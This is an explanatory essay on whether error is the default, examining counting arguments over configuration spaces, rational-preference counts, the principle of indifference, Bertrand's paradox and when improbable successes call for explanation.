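# Is error the default? The argument that success in design and belief needs explaining

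## What it means to say that error is the default

Saying that error is the default means, roughly, that there are many more ways to be wrong than to be right, so a true belief or a working design needs an explanation, while a false or broken one is to be expected. People have made this claim about scientific theories, animal bodies, political opinions and, more recently, the goals that AI systems might acquire.

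In the blog post *… What's a Bias, Again?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006), an American writer on rationality and artificial intelligence, starts from the proverb that there are forty kinds of lunacy but only one kind of common sense. He turns it into a statement about size, writing that truth is "a small region of configuration space to hit". A configuration space is the set of all the ways a thing could be arranged, with each arrangement being one point. In the space of all equations, E = mc² is a single point, which he likens to the winning ticket in a lottery. Error is therefore unexceptional, while success is "a priori so improbable that it requires an explanation" (a priori here means before anyone has looked at the evidence).

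The post appeared on the group blog Overcoming Bias. GreaterWrong, an alternative front end to the discussion site LessWrong, dates it to 1:50 a.m. on 27 November 2006. LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*, an index of the original blog, gives 26 November, and a time zone difference would explain the gap. A later version of the post, *What's a Bias?*, omits the proverb, the equation and the lottery ticket. It keeps the definition of bias that the passage had introduced, so the definition evidently does not depend on the argument about sizes.

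### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument has five steps:

1. The thing in question (an equation, a protein, a mind) has a configuration space.
2. The target, meaning the part of the space that counts as success, contains few of the points.
3. A measure, meaning a rule that says how much weight each part of the space gets, gives the target little weight.
4. No selection process favours the target. A selection process is whatever makes some points likelier to come up than others, such as evidence, natural selection, training or a designer's choice.
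5. So expect a miss.

Yudkowsky states only the first two steps outright. His lottery comparison implies the measure, because lotteries are designed to make every ticket equally likely. No such design makes equations equally likely, and how small a target looks can depend on the measure someone picks. The fourth step is implicit in the words "a priori". He also concedes that the space is sometimes small. "She loves me, she loves me not" has two answers, and a guesser gets it right half the time.

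*The Second Law of Thermodynamics Is the First Law of Psychology* (Tooby, Cosmides and Barrett, 2003), a paper in evolutionary psychology, gives a more complete version of the argument and applies it to organisms. Hardly any mixtures of protein polymers are transparent, yet the lens of the eye is. Few possible lens shapes would focus light into an image, and few possible orientations would put the retina in the focal plane. Arrangements of atoms that do nothing vastly outnumber those that work, and under the second law of thermodynamics physical systems drift towards more probable states. So matter left to itself should not form eyes, and existing eyes should decay.

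This is a better case than the equations, because jostling molecules do something like a random draw among arrangements, which gives step 3 a basis in physics. But Tooby and colleagues reject step 4 for living things. Organisms copy themselves, the copies vary, and the variants that work better leave more copies, so natural selection pushes towards the target. They add that selection is the only known natural process that can do this. The count of arrangements supports the conclusion that something favoured function, but identifying what did so requires biology.

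### Explaining success and predicting failure

The five steps can be used to explain a success or to predict a failure. To explain a success, someone notes that it would have been very improbable without selection and infers that some cause favoured the target, so step 4 is false. Tooby and colleagues reason this way about the eye, and Yudkowsky's sentence expresses the same reasoning. To predict a failure, someone who has not yet seen the outcome reasons that it will be a failure because most of the space is failure. This prediction needs step 4 as an extra premise, which the size of the space doesn't establish.

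A little arithmetic shows how differently the two readings depend on that size. Let *m* be the target's share of the measure, *p* the probability that a selection process towards the target is at work in the case at hand, and *r* the probability that such a process hits. Then

$$P(\text{success}) = pr + (1-p)m.$$

Suppose *m* is one in a million, *p* is one in a hundred and *r* is a half. The chance of success is then about 0.5%. If the space were a thousand times larger and the target stayed the same, the chance would still be about 0.5%, because nearly all of it comes from *pr*. The vastness of the space makes the argument sound persuasive, but it barely affects the forecast once there is an appreciable chance that selection is at work.

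For the explanatory reading it matters a great deal. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the probability that selection was at work, given a success, as

$$P(\text{selection} \mid \text{success}) = \frac{pr}{pr + (1-p)m},$$

which with the same numbers is 99.98%. The inference isn't automatic, though. If selection was itself a one-in-a-million prospect to begin with, the figure drops to about a third, and luck becomes the better guess.

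An argument proves too much when its reasoning would also establish something that everyone knows to be false. Suppose a man wants to phone his sister. The space contains ten billion ten-digit strings and the target is the one that reaches her, so any measure that treats the strings evenly gives the target almost no weight. If that were enough, he should expect a wrong number every time, yet people routinely reach their sisters by phone. The predictive reading fails here because he has her number stored, which makes step 4 false. The explanatory reading still holds, since the stored number is the reason the call succeeded.

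Tooby and colleagues point out that *Gray's Anatomy* describes tens of thousands of details of the human body, and that these descriptions have been accurate for billions of people born since. If we considered only the number of ways a body's parts could be arranged, we would expect each of those births to have gone wrong.

### Four senses of "default"

Much of the trouble comes from the word "default", which can mean at least four things.

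- Success is rare in the space. This is a claim about steps 1 to 3 and says nothing yet about any actual belief or design.
- An unguided process would probably produce error. This adds step 4, in conditional form: if nothing selects for success, expect failure.
- Error has been usual in history. This is an empirical claim, and historians could check it without knowing what a configuration space is.
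- Error needs no explanation, in the way that a body moving in a straight line at constant speed needs none in Newton's physics.

Something can easily be the default in one of these senses and not in another. Working eyes are rare among possible arrangements but usual among vertebrates. A medical error that lasted a thousand years was usual in its time, but a historian would still want to explain why it survived.

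Dan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Sussex, has defended a version of this view that draws on history. According to *Why do People Believe False Things?* (2024), a blogger's summary of his essay, he borrows a method that Joseph Heath named "explanatory inversion". Nearly everyone was poor until recently, so wealth needs explaining rather than poverty. In the same way, Williams argues, the puzzle is why people sometimes believe what is true. He reasons that the truth about subjects like the economy or the climate is complicated, that nearly everything anyone believes about them comes through long chains of testimony, and that status-seeking and tribal loyalty distort beliefs.

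This seems right as an account of opinion on large public questions. But his reasons are fairly detailed explanations of error, which fits poorly with the idea that error needs no explanation. They also don't apply to the many everyday beliefs that people get right, such as where they live and whether it is raining.

### Aristotle, Descartes and Popper

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that one can fail in many ways but succeed in only one, which makes it easy to miss the mark and hard to hit it. He connects this with the Pythagorean conjecture that evil belongs to the unlimited and good to the limited. He uses it to support the view that virtue is a mean. On this view, there is a right amount of anger or fear for a given person and occasion, and one can feel too much or too little.

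Aristotle describes virtue as a settled state of character that "both finds and chooses that which is intermediate", so he does not predict that everyone will be vicious. In terms of the five steps, virtue is a selection process, and it is worth having because the target is hard to hit.

Descartes had to explain error rather than success. In the fourth of his *Meditations on First Philosophy*, he has already concluded that God exists and is no deceiver, so he has to ask how a creature of such a God can be wrong about anything. He traces his errors to two faculties acting together, the understanding and the will. The understanding alone affirms and denies nothing. Mistakes arise when the will, which reaches further, assents to what the understanding has not clearly grasped. Descartes in effect starts with a selection process that never fails when people use it properly (*r* = 1), so every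 error needs explaining.

In *On the Sources of Knowledge and of Ignorance*, a lecture to the British Academy on 20 January 1960, the philosopher of science Karl Popper attacked the assumption that error needs explaining and knowledge does not. He traced it to the doctrine that truth, once unveiled, is always recognisable as truth, which he called "manifest truth". This doctrine, he observed, "creates the need to explain falsehood". He found the doctrine in Descartes, where God's truthfulness guarantees it, and in Francis Bacon, where Nature is an open book that a pure mind cannot misread.

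Popper was bothered by how people explain error when they assume that anyone can see the truth. They conclude that those who don't see it must be refusing to, or that somebody must have poisoned their minds. He calls the second idea the conspiracy theory of ignorance, and finds it in the Marxist picture of a capitalist press and in the eighteenth century's stock figure of the fraudulent priest.

Popper's own view is that "truth is often hard to come by". He supports it with historical evidence and doesn't estimate how many beliefs are false. False beliefs have survived for thousands of years despite experience, with or without a conspiracy to maintain them. Descartes, for example, based his physics only on ideas he found clear and distinct, and it was mistaken. This evidence shows that manifest truth is a bad theory. It doesn't show that most beliefs are false, still less that falsehood needs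 no explanation, and Popper claims neither.

Popper did not regard the doctrine of human fallibility as pessimistic. He argues later in the lecture that saying people often miss the truth by a wide margin implies that there is an objective truth to miss, and that the way to look for it is to hunt persistently for one's own errors. Such criticism is also a selection process, and it requires people only to recognise some errors, not to know the truth in advance.

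Williams makes a similar complaint about the debate over misinformation. In *Awareness of your own biases is the best defence against misinformation* (The Irish Times, 2025), he finds the same assumption in people on the left and right who think their opponents have caught a mind virus. He attributes it to naivety about how self-evident the truth is on complicated matters.

### Bias as one kind of error

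Even if error is ordinary, biases can be singled out by their cause. Yudkowsky treats them as one group among the obstacles to truth. Some errors occur because information is hard to get, and others because there is too little computing power. A cognitive bias is a systematic error that arises instead from how the mind is built. He suggests that parts of the mind may have evolved to win political arguments or to agree with the neighbours. A useful shortcut may also have side effects, as when people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind (the availability heuristic).

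He distinguishes biases from "mistakes", which come from particular false beliefs and are easier to correct, and from the effects of brain damage and local culture. Plato's ignorance of general relativity was not a bias, because he had no way to learn about it. But if a universal human instinct for self-promotion led Plato, a philosopher, to think philosophers would make the best kings, that was a bias.

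The boundaries of "bias" are not sharp. Commenters on *What's a Bias?* asked whether the shape of a mind's machinery can be separated from its limited computing power, and what happens to a "universal" bias when someone finds a culture without it. Other contributors to the same blog defined bias differently. According to Alignment Forum's *Overcoming Bias* index, Nick Bostrom defined it as a non-rational factor that pushes beliefs systematically in one direction, while Robin Hanson preferred "cheaply avoidable error".

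On any of these definitions, bias fits poorly with the claim that error needs no explanation. If nothing steered how a mind formed beliefs, its errors should scatter across the whole space of possible beliefs. Biased errors cluster in a small region, as true beliefs do, so something must have favoured that region, and it may even have been useful. McKay and Efferson discuss error management theory, a proposal in evolutionary psychology on which one type of wrong decision can do much more harm than another. They argue that a tendency to avoid the more harmful error can rest on beliefs that depart systematically from what the evidence supports, and that such beliefs can be adaptive for that reason. Selection would then still shape the mind's beliefs, but by favouring something other than truth.

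Yudkowsky still prefers to study success. "Failurespace is wide", he writes, so it is hard to describe, whereas success-space is narrower and "therefore more can be said about it". He supports this with the saying that there is more to say about a single apple than about all the apples in the world, because what is true of one apple may not be true of another.

His practical advice, to build skill at finding the truth and not merely avoid errors, may well be good, but the apple analogy doesn't quite support it. Whatever is true of all apples is true of any single apple, so there is at least as much to say about the single apple. True beliefs are not a subset of false ones, and size alone doesn't settle which group is easier to describe. Econlib, an economics site, has published a defence of talking about bias that supports the opposite conclusion. On that view, telling people to fight error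 is like telling investors to buy low and sell high, whereas naming a bias tells them where the errors lie. A long multiplication problem has infinitely many possible wrong answers, but a teacher marking it mostly sees the few that come from a forgotten carry.

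## Counting the possible answers, and what a count can show

Yudkowsky calls E = mc² a tiny dot in the space of all equations, but he never counts the equations. A count makes steps 2 and 3 of the argument easier to judge. In *Most Minds are Irrational* (2024), David Manheim, who writes about AI safety, did a count for preferences to make precise the intuition that only a tiny fraction of all possible minds would be rational.

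### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose a shop sells *k* items, and an agent prefers one item or the other in every pair. There are *k*(*k* − 1)/2 pairs with two possible answers each, which makes 2^(*k*(*k* − 1)/2) possible sets of preferences. Some of these sets contain a cycle: the agent prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple. An agent without cycles can write all the items in one list, from best to worst, and always choose whichever is higher. There are *k*! such lists (that is, *k* × (*k* − 1) × … × 1), so the share of sets without cycles is

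$$\frac{k!}{2^{k(k-1)/2}}.$$

| Items | Possible sets of preferences | Sets without cycles | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 8 | 6 | 75% |
| 4 | 64 | 24 | 37.5% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 720 | 2.2% |
| 10 | 35 trillion | 3.6 million | about 1 in 10 million |

Manheim takes freedom from cycles as a minimal requirement of rationality, and concludes that in this narrow setting almost no minds are rational.

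The usual argument that cyclic preferences are irrational is the money pump. Manheim's shopper would rather have a candy bar than two dollars but will sell a candy bar for one dollar, so every round of buying and selling costs him a dollar. Gustafsson (2022) gives a longer example in *Money-Pump Arguments*. An academic prefers a full professorship at $5,000 to an associate professorship at $5,500, the associate post to an assistant professorship at $6,000, and the assistant post to the full one. The dean charges her $20 for each swap to a contract she prefers. After three swaps, she has her original contract and is $60 poorer.

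She can escape if she knows the dean's plan. She starts with the full professorship, and he offers first the assistant post, then the associate post, then the full one again. She foresees that she would accept the last swap, so accepting the middle one would leave her where she began, with less money. She would rather stay an assistant professor, so she accepts only the first swap.

Gustafsson repairs the pump by having the exploiter ask for the money at the start. In the dean example, the professor can pay now and keep the full professorship. If she refuses, the exploiter offers her the associate post, and if she refuses that, the assistant post. If she turns down everything, she keeps the full professorship for free. But she knows that she would take the assistant post over the full one at the last offer, and so would take the associate post at the offer before it. If she refuses to pay,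 she will therefore become an associate professor, and she prefers the full post even with the fee. So she pays for something she could have kept for nothing, despite knowing the whole set-up in advance. Some philosophers reply that she could resolve at the start to refuse every offer and stick to it, which Gustafsson also disputes. His repaired version seems good enough to grant Manheim that preference cycles are a fault.

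### The same agents, drawn by score

Manheim's percentages are probabilities only if something like a coin flip decides the preference between each pair of items. Suppose instead that each item gets a random score between 0 and 1, and the agent prefers whichever item scores higher. Ties have probability zero. If the apple outscores the banana and the banana outscores the cherry, the apple also outscores the cherry, so no agent drawn this way has cyclic preferences, however many items there are.

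Both procedures draw from the same configuration space, which for ten items has 35 trillion points. Coin flips spread the measure evenly over all of them, while random scores put all of it on the 3.6 million points without cycles. The target has the same number of points in both cases, but its share of the measure is one in ten million with coin flips and 100% with random scores. So step 2 of the argument is true in both cases, but step 3 is true only for the coin flips.

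Manheim admits that he allowed arbitrary lists of preferences and "then triumphantly claimed that most preferences were irrational". If he had counted only orderings, he says, he would have concluded that all agents were rational. He also grants that people don't choose their preferences at random.

Several groups have tested language models to see which procedure real agents resemble. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes and then looked at the outcomes three at a time. Coin flips would produce a cycle in a quarter of these triples (two of the eight possible sets of answers). The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of them. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) reports that cycles become rarer as capability rises, with a correlation of −0.67 across 20 models. Some of the cycles came from models that favoured whichever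 option was in a particular position, and the correlation was −0.60 when the worst of these models were excluded.

Still, the models don't behave quite like agents with one fixed list of scores. If a model with a single ranking plus random noise chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 80% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that every model tested broke this rule more often than such noise could explain. *Incoherent Values?* (2026) tested whether a model that prefers A to B also prefers an improved A to B, and concluded that current models are less coherent than earlier work had suggested. Even so, these models' choices are much closer to those produced by random scores than to those produced by coin flips.

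### Rarity in bits

A small version of Yudkowsky's space of equations is easy to write down. Let the candidates be

$$E = m^a c^b,$$

where *E* is energy, *m* is mass, *c* is the speed of light, and the exponents *a* and *b* are whole numbers from −5 to 5. There are 11 × 11 = 121 candidates. Energy has the units kg·m²/s², and the right-hand side has the units kg^*a* (m/s)^*b*, which match only if *a* = 1 and *b* = 2. So units alone rule out 120 of the 121, before anyone does an experiment. They leave the constant in front open, since E = ½mc² would pass as well. And whoever wrote down the candidates had already decided that mass and the speed of light were the quantities that mattered, which was arguably the harder part.

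A convenient way to express how much work the units did is in bits. If a target fills a fraction *f* of the space, hitting it takes

$$\log_2 (1/f)$$

bits of selection, where each bit cuts the possibilities in half. One candidate in 121 takes 6.9 bits, and Manheim's ten items take about 23. The ten-digit phone number of the earlier example takes 33. In Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* (2007) the example is a pool of 100 million hypotheses, which calls for about 27 bits of evidence. A weaker test, which a wrong hypothesis passes one time in a million, would supply about 20 bits and leave roughly a hundred candidates.

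Yudkowsky concludes that Einstein must already have had a great deal of evidence when the equations of general relativity first occurred to him. One commenter objected that most theorists who feel sure of their theory are wrong, so Einstein may have reasoned as they did and been lucky. The objection is partly fair, because a count of bits shows how improbable a lucky guess would be on a given measure, but ruling out luck also requires knowing how many people were guessing.

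The same formula works when some outcomes are better than others. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, takes *f* to be the share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives the example of reaching the second best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so *f* is a quarter and the formula gives two bits.

Any figure in bits depends on a measure, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. *How to measure optimisation power* (2012) cites the usual explanation that a one-in-a-million solution would need a million random tries, and asks what exactly a random try is. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post complained that the figure depends more on the size of the problem space than on anything else.

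The equations support the commenter's point. If the exponents can be any integers from −100 to 100, there are 40,401 candidates, and specifying the target takes 15 bits instead of 7. If the exponents can be any real numbers, the target's share of the candidates is zero and the number of bits is infinite. In each case, matching the units gives the same equation through the same two lines of algebra.

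Something similar is true of preferences. Ten items make 45 pairs, but anyone can rank the items with at most 22 well-chosen comparisons and then read the other 23 answers off the list. Answering from a ranking is enough to account for all of Manheim's 23 bits. A large number of bits therefore means a process that chose answers at random would almost certainly fail, but it doesn't mean success is hard to achieve by other means.

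### The principle of indifference

People who count possibilities usually justify giving them equal weight by the principle of indifference, which assigns possibilities equal probability when nothing is known to favour one over another. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used this idea to define probability as the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of equally possible cases. Some writers on AI have applied the principle to the goals a trained system might acquire.

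The principle of indifference has a strong intuitive basis, which Michael Huemer's *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic* (2009) sets out. If someone had more reason to believe one alternative than another, she would have a reason to prefer it, so if she has no such reason, her grounds for both must be equally good.

But the principle needs a list of alternatives, and there are usually several possible lists. Huemer imagines an unknown playing card in someone's pocket. The chance that it is the four of clubs seems to be 1/52. Someone could also reason that the card is a three, a four or something else (a third each), and that a four is either a club or not (a half each), which gives 1/6. Nobody finds the second list tempting, though explaining what is wrong with it takes some thought.

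In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described a case with no obvious best list. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners touching the circle, and someone draws a chord (a straight line joining two points of the circle) at random. Bertrand asked how likely the chord is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- **Random endpoints.** Pick two points on the circle and join them. Turn the triangle so that one corner sits at the first point. The chord is longer than a side only if the second point lies on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The answer is 1/3.
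- **Random distance from the centre.** Pick a radius, pick a point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies in the inner half of the radius. The answer is 1/2.
- **Random midpoint.** Pick a point anywhere inside the circle and draw the chord that has it as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point falls inside a smaller circle with half the radius, and that circle has a quarter of the area. The answer is 1/4.

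All three methods draw from the same set of chords, but "most chords are shorter than the side" is true only if one picks endpoints or midpoints at random. If one picks distances at random, exactly half of the chords are shorter.

In 1973 the physicist Edwin Jaynes tried to show that Bertrand's problem has a single answer. Bertrand doesn't specify the circle's size or position, so Jaynes required that the answer stay the same when either changes, as it would for straws thrown from far away. This gives 1/2. In 2015 Alon Drory showed that the same requirements yield Bertrand's other two answers if one starts from a different physical procedure, such as throwing a dart to fix the chord's midpoint, so the procedure seems to have determined Jaynes's answer too.

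Bas van Fraassen's cube factory raises the same problem with less geometry. In the version Schwarz describes in *Simplicity and indifference*, a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 2 cm, and the question is how likely the next cube is to have a side of at most 1 cm. Weighting all lengths equally gives 1/2, while weighting all volumes equally, from 0 to 8 cm³, gives 1/8. Weighting all face areas equally would give 1/4.

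### Huemer's rule

Huemer proposes to apply indifference at the most basic level of explanation. If one variable explains another, we should assign equal weights to values of the first. Suppose Sue's 100-mile drive took between one and two hours, and we want the probability that it took less than an hour and a half. Weighting all times equally gives 1/2. Weighting all average speeds equally gives 2/3, because they range from 50 to 100 miles per hour and any speed above 66.7 is fast enough. Her speed caused the trip's duration, so Huemer's answer is 2/3.

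Another of Huemer's examples closely resembles a counting argument. Someone has built a conscious brain and put it in one of four million possible physical states, of which 100,000 are painful, 50,000 are pleasant and the rest are neutral. Huemer thinks the probability should be spread evenly over the physical states, because the physical state determines how the brain feels. The chance of pain is then 2.5%, and he thinks it plainly wrong to give pain, pleasure and neutrality a third each. The example supports counting arrangements of parts, provided the arrangements are the most basic thing in the case.

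However, Huemer's main purpose was to stop indifference from proving too much. Imagine a process that produces A or B on each trial, about which nobody knows anything else. With equal weight on every possible sequence of results, the process looks like a fair coin, and after 98 As in a row the chance of another A is still 1/2. Reasoning in this way, nobody could ever learn from experience. Huemer replies that the process has some underlying chance of producing A, and that this chance explains the sequence. If the equal weights go on the possible values of the chance, then after *i* As in a row the probability of another is

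$$\frac{i+1}{i+2},$$

which is 99% after 98 As.

In *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, Robert Smithson objects that the calculation assumes the chance stays the same over time. Huemer answers by giving some probability to the hypothesis that the chance is stable and the rest to its denial, on which past results are no guide at all. A long run of As then counts heavily in favour of stability. Smithson adds a third hypothesis, that the chance was stable up to now and is zero from now on. This fits 98 As exactly as well as lasting stability does, and if the two start out equally probable, the probability of another A is just under 1/2. So the result still depends on which hypotheses we list, and moving to a deeper level doesn't obviously settle which list to use. Weighting hypotheses by their simplicity would favour lasting stability, but that goes beyond the principle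 of indifference.

Huemer admits that his rule leaves some cases open, and Smithson doubts that it settles the cube factory problem. The rule probably would settle it if we knew how the factory worked. If a saw cuts each side to a random length, length is basic. If a nozzle pours a random amount of metal into an adjustable mould, volume is basic. Manheim's agents are similar. If an agent first scores each item and then compares the scores, the scores are basic and cycles don't occur. If it learns each comparison separately, the comparisons are basic and cycles will be common. We have to find out how the agent works, and counting sets of preferences doesn't show that.

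### Targets that are small on every reasonable measure

A defender of counting can sometimes avoid choosing one right measure by showing that the target is small on every reasonable one. Under Bertrand's three methods of drawing a random chord, the chance that it is at least 99.99% as long as the circle's diameter is about 0.9% for random endpoints, 1.4% for random distances from the centre and 0.02% for random midpoints. The largest chance is about seventy times the smallest, but such a chord is rare under all three methods.

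Manheim thinks chess is a case of this kind. He uses an estimate by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, that a player has about 30 reasonable moves at each turn of a 40-move game. If one of them is best each time, and we define an agent by the moves it makes, about one agent in 10⁵⁹ plays perfectly (Manheim rounds this to 10⁶⁰). He also considers agents that may try to move any of 16 pieces to any of the 63 other squares, and that forfeit the game if the move is illegal. They have about a thousand options a turn, so if that number stayed the same throughout the game, about one in 10¹²⁰ would play perfectly. He regards this larger space as biased because he filled it with bad moves, but perfect play is extremely rare in both. He also argues that we can't simply assume perfect players, as we could assume orderings, because solving chess is computationally out of reach.

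The defence is much better for chess than for preferences, but it depends heavily on which measures count as "reasonable". Manheim mentions another set of players, the chess programs that a language model would write after training on chess games, and these would surely beat random movers. A defender would want to exclude them because training has already favoured good play. That is fair, but then the claim is only that the target is small on every measure that leaves selection out, and the defender still needs step 4. The random scores are harder to exclude, because nobody chose them to avoid cycles and they are at least as natural as flipping a coin for every pair. Every set of preferences they produce falls within the target.

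### Yes/no questions and partial success

The share of possible answers that are right also depends on what counts as an answer. Any claim can be turned into a yes/no question, and a guesser lacks only one bit of the information needed to answer it. Of the 121 statements of the form "E = m^*a* c^*b*", one has the right exponents, so 120 of their 121 denials are true. Exactly half of the 242 statements and denials are therefore true.

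The same holds for any collection in which every statement comes with its negation. So the claim that most possible beliefs are false can't hold for beliefs of every kind. Falsehoods are the majority among specific answers that exclude one another, like the 121 equations. Truths such as "energy is not m³c⁻⁴" are easy to collect but of little use to anyone who wants to know what energy is.

Success may also come in degrees. Suppose someone guesses the height of Mont Blanc, knowing only that it is between 0 and 10,000 metres. Counting every height in that range equally, she has about one chance in ten million of being right to the nearest millimetre, which is the same 23 bits as Manheim's ten items. Her chance of being within 100 metres is one in fifty, or fewer than six bits, and that would be accurate enough for most conversations about mountains.

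Preferences can be approximately right too. *Counting Tournaments with a Specified Number of Circular Triads* (Harris and McShane 2024) counts tournaments in which everyone plays everyone else, sorted by the number of three-player loops (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A). These tournaments are mathematically the same as Manheim's sets of preferences. With six items, 720 of the 32,768 sets have no loops, 960 have one and 2,240 have two. An observer who tolerates up to two loops therefore accepts 12% of the sets, instead of the 2.2% that have none.

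Ten items form 120 triples, and an agent that chose by coin flip would have 30 loops on average. About one set in 59,000 has five loops or fewer, by Harris and McShane's formulas. Specifying that target takes 16 bits rather than 23, so it is more than a hundred times larger than Manheim's but still very small.

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematics of agents, raised the same point with Manheim about chess. Only perfect play is optimal, but a player rated 2500 is better than one rated 1800, who is better than one rated 1000, which means many imperfect players are still somewhat rational. Manheim answered that almost all possible players would probably fail even this looser test. His evidence was the program Brutus RND, which picks a legal move at random. It is rated 255 against amateur chess programs and only occasionally beats some of the worst of them.

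How much tolerance for error helps depends on whether some parts of a success are useful without the others. Suppose a person guesses the answers to twenty unrelated yes/no questions. On average she will get ten right. She has about a 2% chance of getting at least fifteen right, but only about one chance in a million of getting all twenty. The same numbers apply to a machine with twenty parts, each of which independently works half the time. If the machine needs all twenty parts, it will almost never run, but if any fifteen are enough, it will run about one time in fifty. Eyes are probably somewhere in between. An eye with no retina is useless, but one with a blurry lens still lets an animal notice a predator's shadow.

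## When a success calls for an explanation

Yudkowsky holds that success requires an explanation because it was improbable beforehand. But in a large space of possibilities, every particular outcome is improbable, including each error. E = m³c⁻⁴ is only one of the many possible equations, just as E = mc² is, yet if a student writes it in an exam, nobody looks for a hidden cause that led her to that equation rather than another.

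The solution is to compare how probable the outcome is under different hypotheses about its cause. Suppose a student answers all twenty yes/no questions on a test correctly. If she guessed, the probability of that result was 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. If she knew the subject well enough to be right 90% of the time, it was 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12. Her score is therefore about 127,000 times more likely if she knew the subject that well than if she guessed.

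Now suppose she gets questions 1, 4, 5, 8, 9, 11, 14, 15, 18 and 20 right and the others wrong. A guesser would produce this exact string with probability 2⁻²⁰, the same as for a perfect score. But a student who is right 90% of the time would produce it only about three or four times in a hundred billion, so the string favours guessing by about 27,000 to 1. Unlike the perfect score, it gives no reason to doubt that she was guessing.

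We could invent a rival explanation that favours the jumbled string, such as that she copied the answer sheet of another test, which had exactly the answers she gave. That would make the string certain, and so a million times likelier than guessing makes it. But there are about a million possible answer sheets, and before the test nobody had a reason to single out this one. The hypothesis therefore starts with only a millionth of the probability we give to copying from a wrong sheet, and the two factors cancel. The string of twenty right answers is different because knowledge, good teaching and cheating all make it likelier than guessing does.

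Laplace, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902), reasoned the same way about letters on a table that spell "Constantinople". He wrote that this arrangement is no less possible than any other, and that if no language used the word, we would not suspect a cause. Since people do use it, he concluded that someone probably put the letters in that order.

### Twenty wrong answers

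A guesser also has only one chance in a million of getting all twenty questions wrong. But a student who misread the instructions and marked the false statements instead of the true ones might be wrong 90% of the time. She would then get all twenty wrong with probability 0.12, again 127,000 times the guesser's chance. She must have the relevant information in some form, because anyone could get a perfect score by reversing her answers. People who do worse than chance in surveys about the state of the world likewise can't merely be ignorant.

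When a question has more than two options, a guesser is more likely to be wrong than right, but the pattern of wrong answers may still need explaining. With five options per question, a guesser will be wrong 80% of the time. Suppose two neighbours both get the same ten questions wrong. If they were guessing independently, the chance that they picked the same wrong option each time is 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million, so an examiner would suspect copying.

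So systematic error needs an explanation as much as a long run of successes does.

How strong the evidence has to be depends on how confident we were that the outcome would be a matter of chance. The philosopher Dan Baras (2019), in *A strike against a striking principle*, gives the exact condition. If *C* is the hypothesis of chance and *E* the outcome, *C* becomes less likely than not when

$$\frac{P(C)}{P(\neg C)} < \frac{P(E \mid \neg C)}{P(E \mid C)}.$$

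If the test was in a language the student had never studied, we might have put the odds at a million to one in favor of her guessing. Her perfect score would reduce those odds only to about 8 to 1.

### Is "calling for explanation" a property of facts?

Paul Horwich, in *Probability and Evidence* (1982), asked why scientists give a theory so much credit for surprising predictions, such as Einstein's prediction that fast-moving clocks run slow. In his account, an improbable outcome is surprising only if it also casts serious doubt on the beliefs that made it seem improbable. This happens when an alternative that had seemed implausible would have made the outcome likely. If a die lands on five ten times in a row, we doubt that it is fair, because a loaded die would do that. The sequence 1642346124 is just as improbable with a fair die, but no such alternative comes to mind.

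Baras (2018), in *Why Do Certain States of Affairs Call Out for Explanation?*, points out that this account treats two conditions as one: that the outcome greatly lowers our confidence in a belief, and that the outcome was likely if the belief was false. Either can hold without the other. An outcome might reduce our confidence in a belief from 90% to 50% although it had only a 0.5% chance of happening if the belief was false. Conversely, a rival hypothesis might give the outcome a 90% chance but be so far-fetched that our confidence in the original belief falls only from 99.9% to 91%.

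Other critics object that we can still be surprised after ruling out every rival explanation. David Harker made this objection in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012), as George Schlesinger had before him. If an infallible oracle told us the die was fair, and it then landed on five ten times running, we would be more astonished than if we had never been told. Baras agrees, but he thinks the objection confuses a feeling with a reason for belief. If we know that the die is fair, we should conclude that the run of fives was luck, however astonishing it is.

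Schlesinger proposed that an outcome calls for explanation if it belongs to an improbable type, as orderly sequences do. But it is hard to say what counts as a type, since a jumbled sequence also belongs to an improbable type, the one containing only that sequence. *Calling for Explanation: An Extraordinary Account* defends Schlesinger by arguing that insurers and scientists pick out relevant types all the time without a theory of how they do it. It also gives the example of a ten-sided die whose rolls give the opening digits of π, which look like a jumble to anyone who doesn't recognise them. Using likelihoods to choose types is less mysterious. The digits of π are a relevant type because people know them and might rig a die to produce them.

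In a later book, *Calling for Explanation* (2022), Baras argues against the idea that some facts have a fixed property of calling for explanation. People use the phrase to mean that they are curious about a fact, that it would be worth investigating, or that it probably has an explanation of some special kind. Confusing these meanings has produced disputes with little substance. For example, Huw Price thinks that the very low entropy (roughly, the high degree of order) of the early universe calls for explanation, and Craig Callender thinks it does not. On Baras's reading, both could be right, because Price means that physicists should look for an explanation, while Callender means that a theory is no worse for lacking one.

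Whether something calls for explanation also depends on what else someone knows. Baras imagines throwing a stone that darts about at random. Here the disorder needs explaining, because stones normally follow smooth curves. He thinks ordinary probability and past experience account for all such cases. Natural constraints often produce simple patterns and people often produce meaningful ones, so when a coin alternates between heads and tails a hundred times, we suspect a mechanism even if we can't say what it is.

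Harjit Bhogal (2024), reviewing the book under the title *Calling for Explanation*, is not persuaded and gives an example from cosmology. The radiation left over from the Big Bang has almost exactly the same temperature, 2.725 kelvin, in every direction. On the older Big Bang theories, some of the regions it comes from were too far apart to have exchanged heat, so those theories had to assume very special starting conditions. Cosmologists regarded this as a serious defect, and it helped motivate the theory of inflation. A random-looking spread of temperatures would not have troubled them. Bhogal doubts that they learned this attitude from experience. If scientists have always favoured theories that explain uniformities, the record of theories they accepted isn't independent evidence that uniformities usually have explanations.

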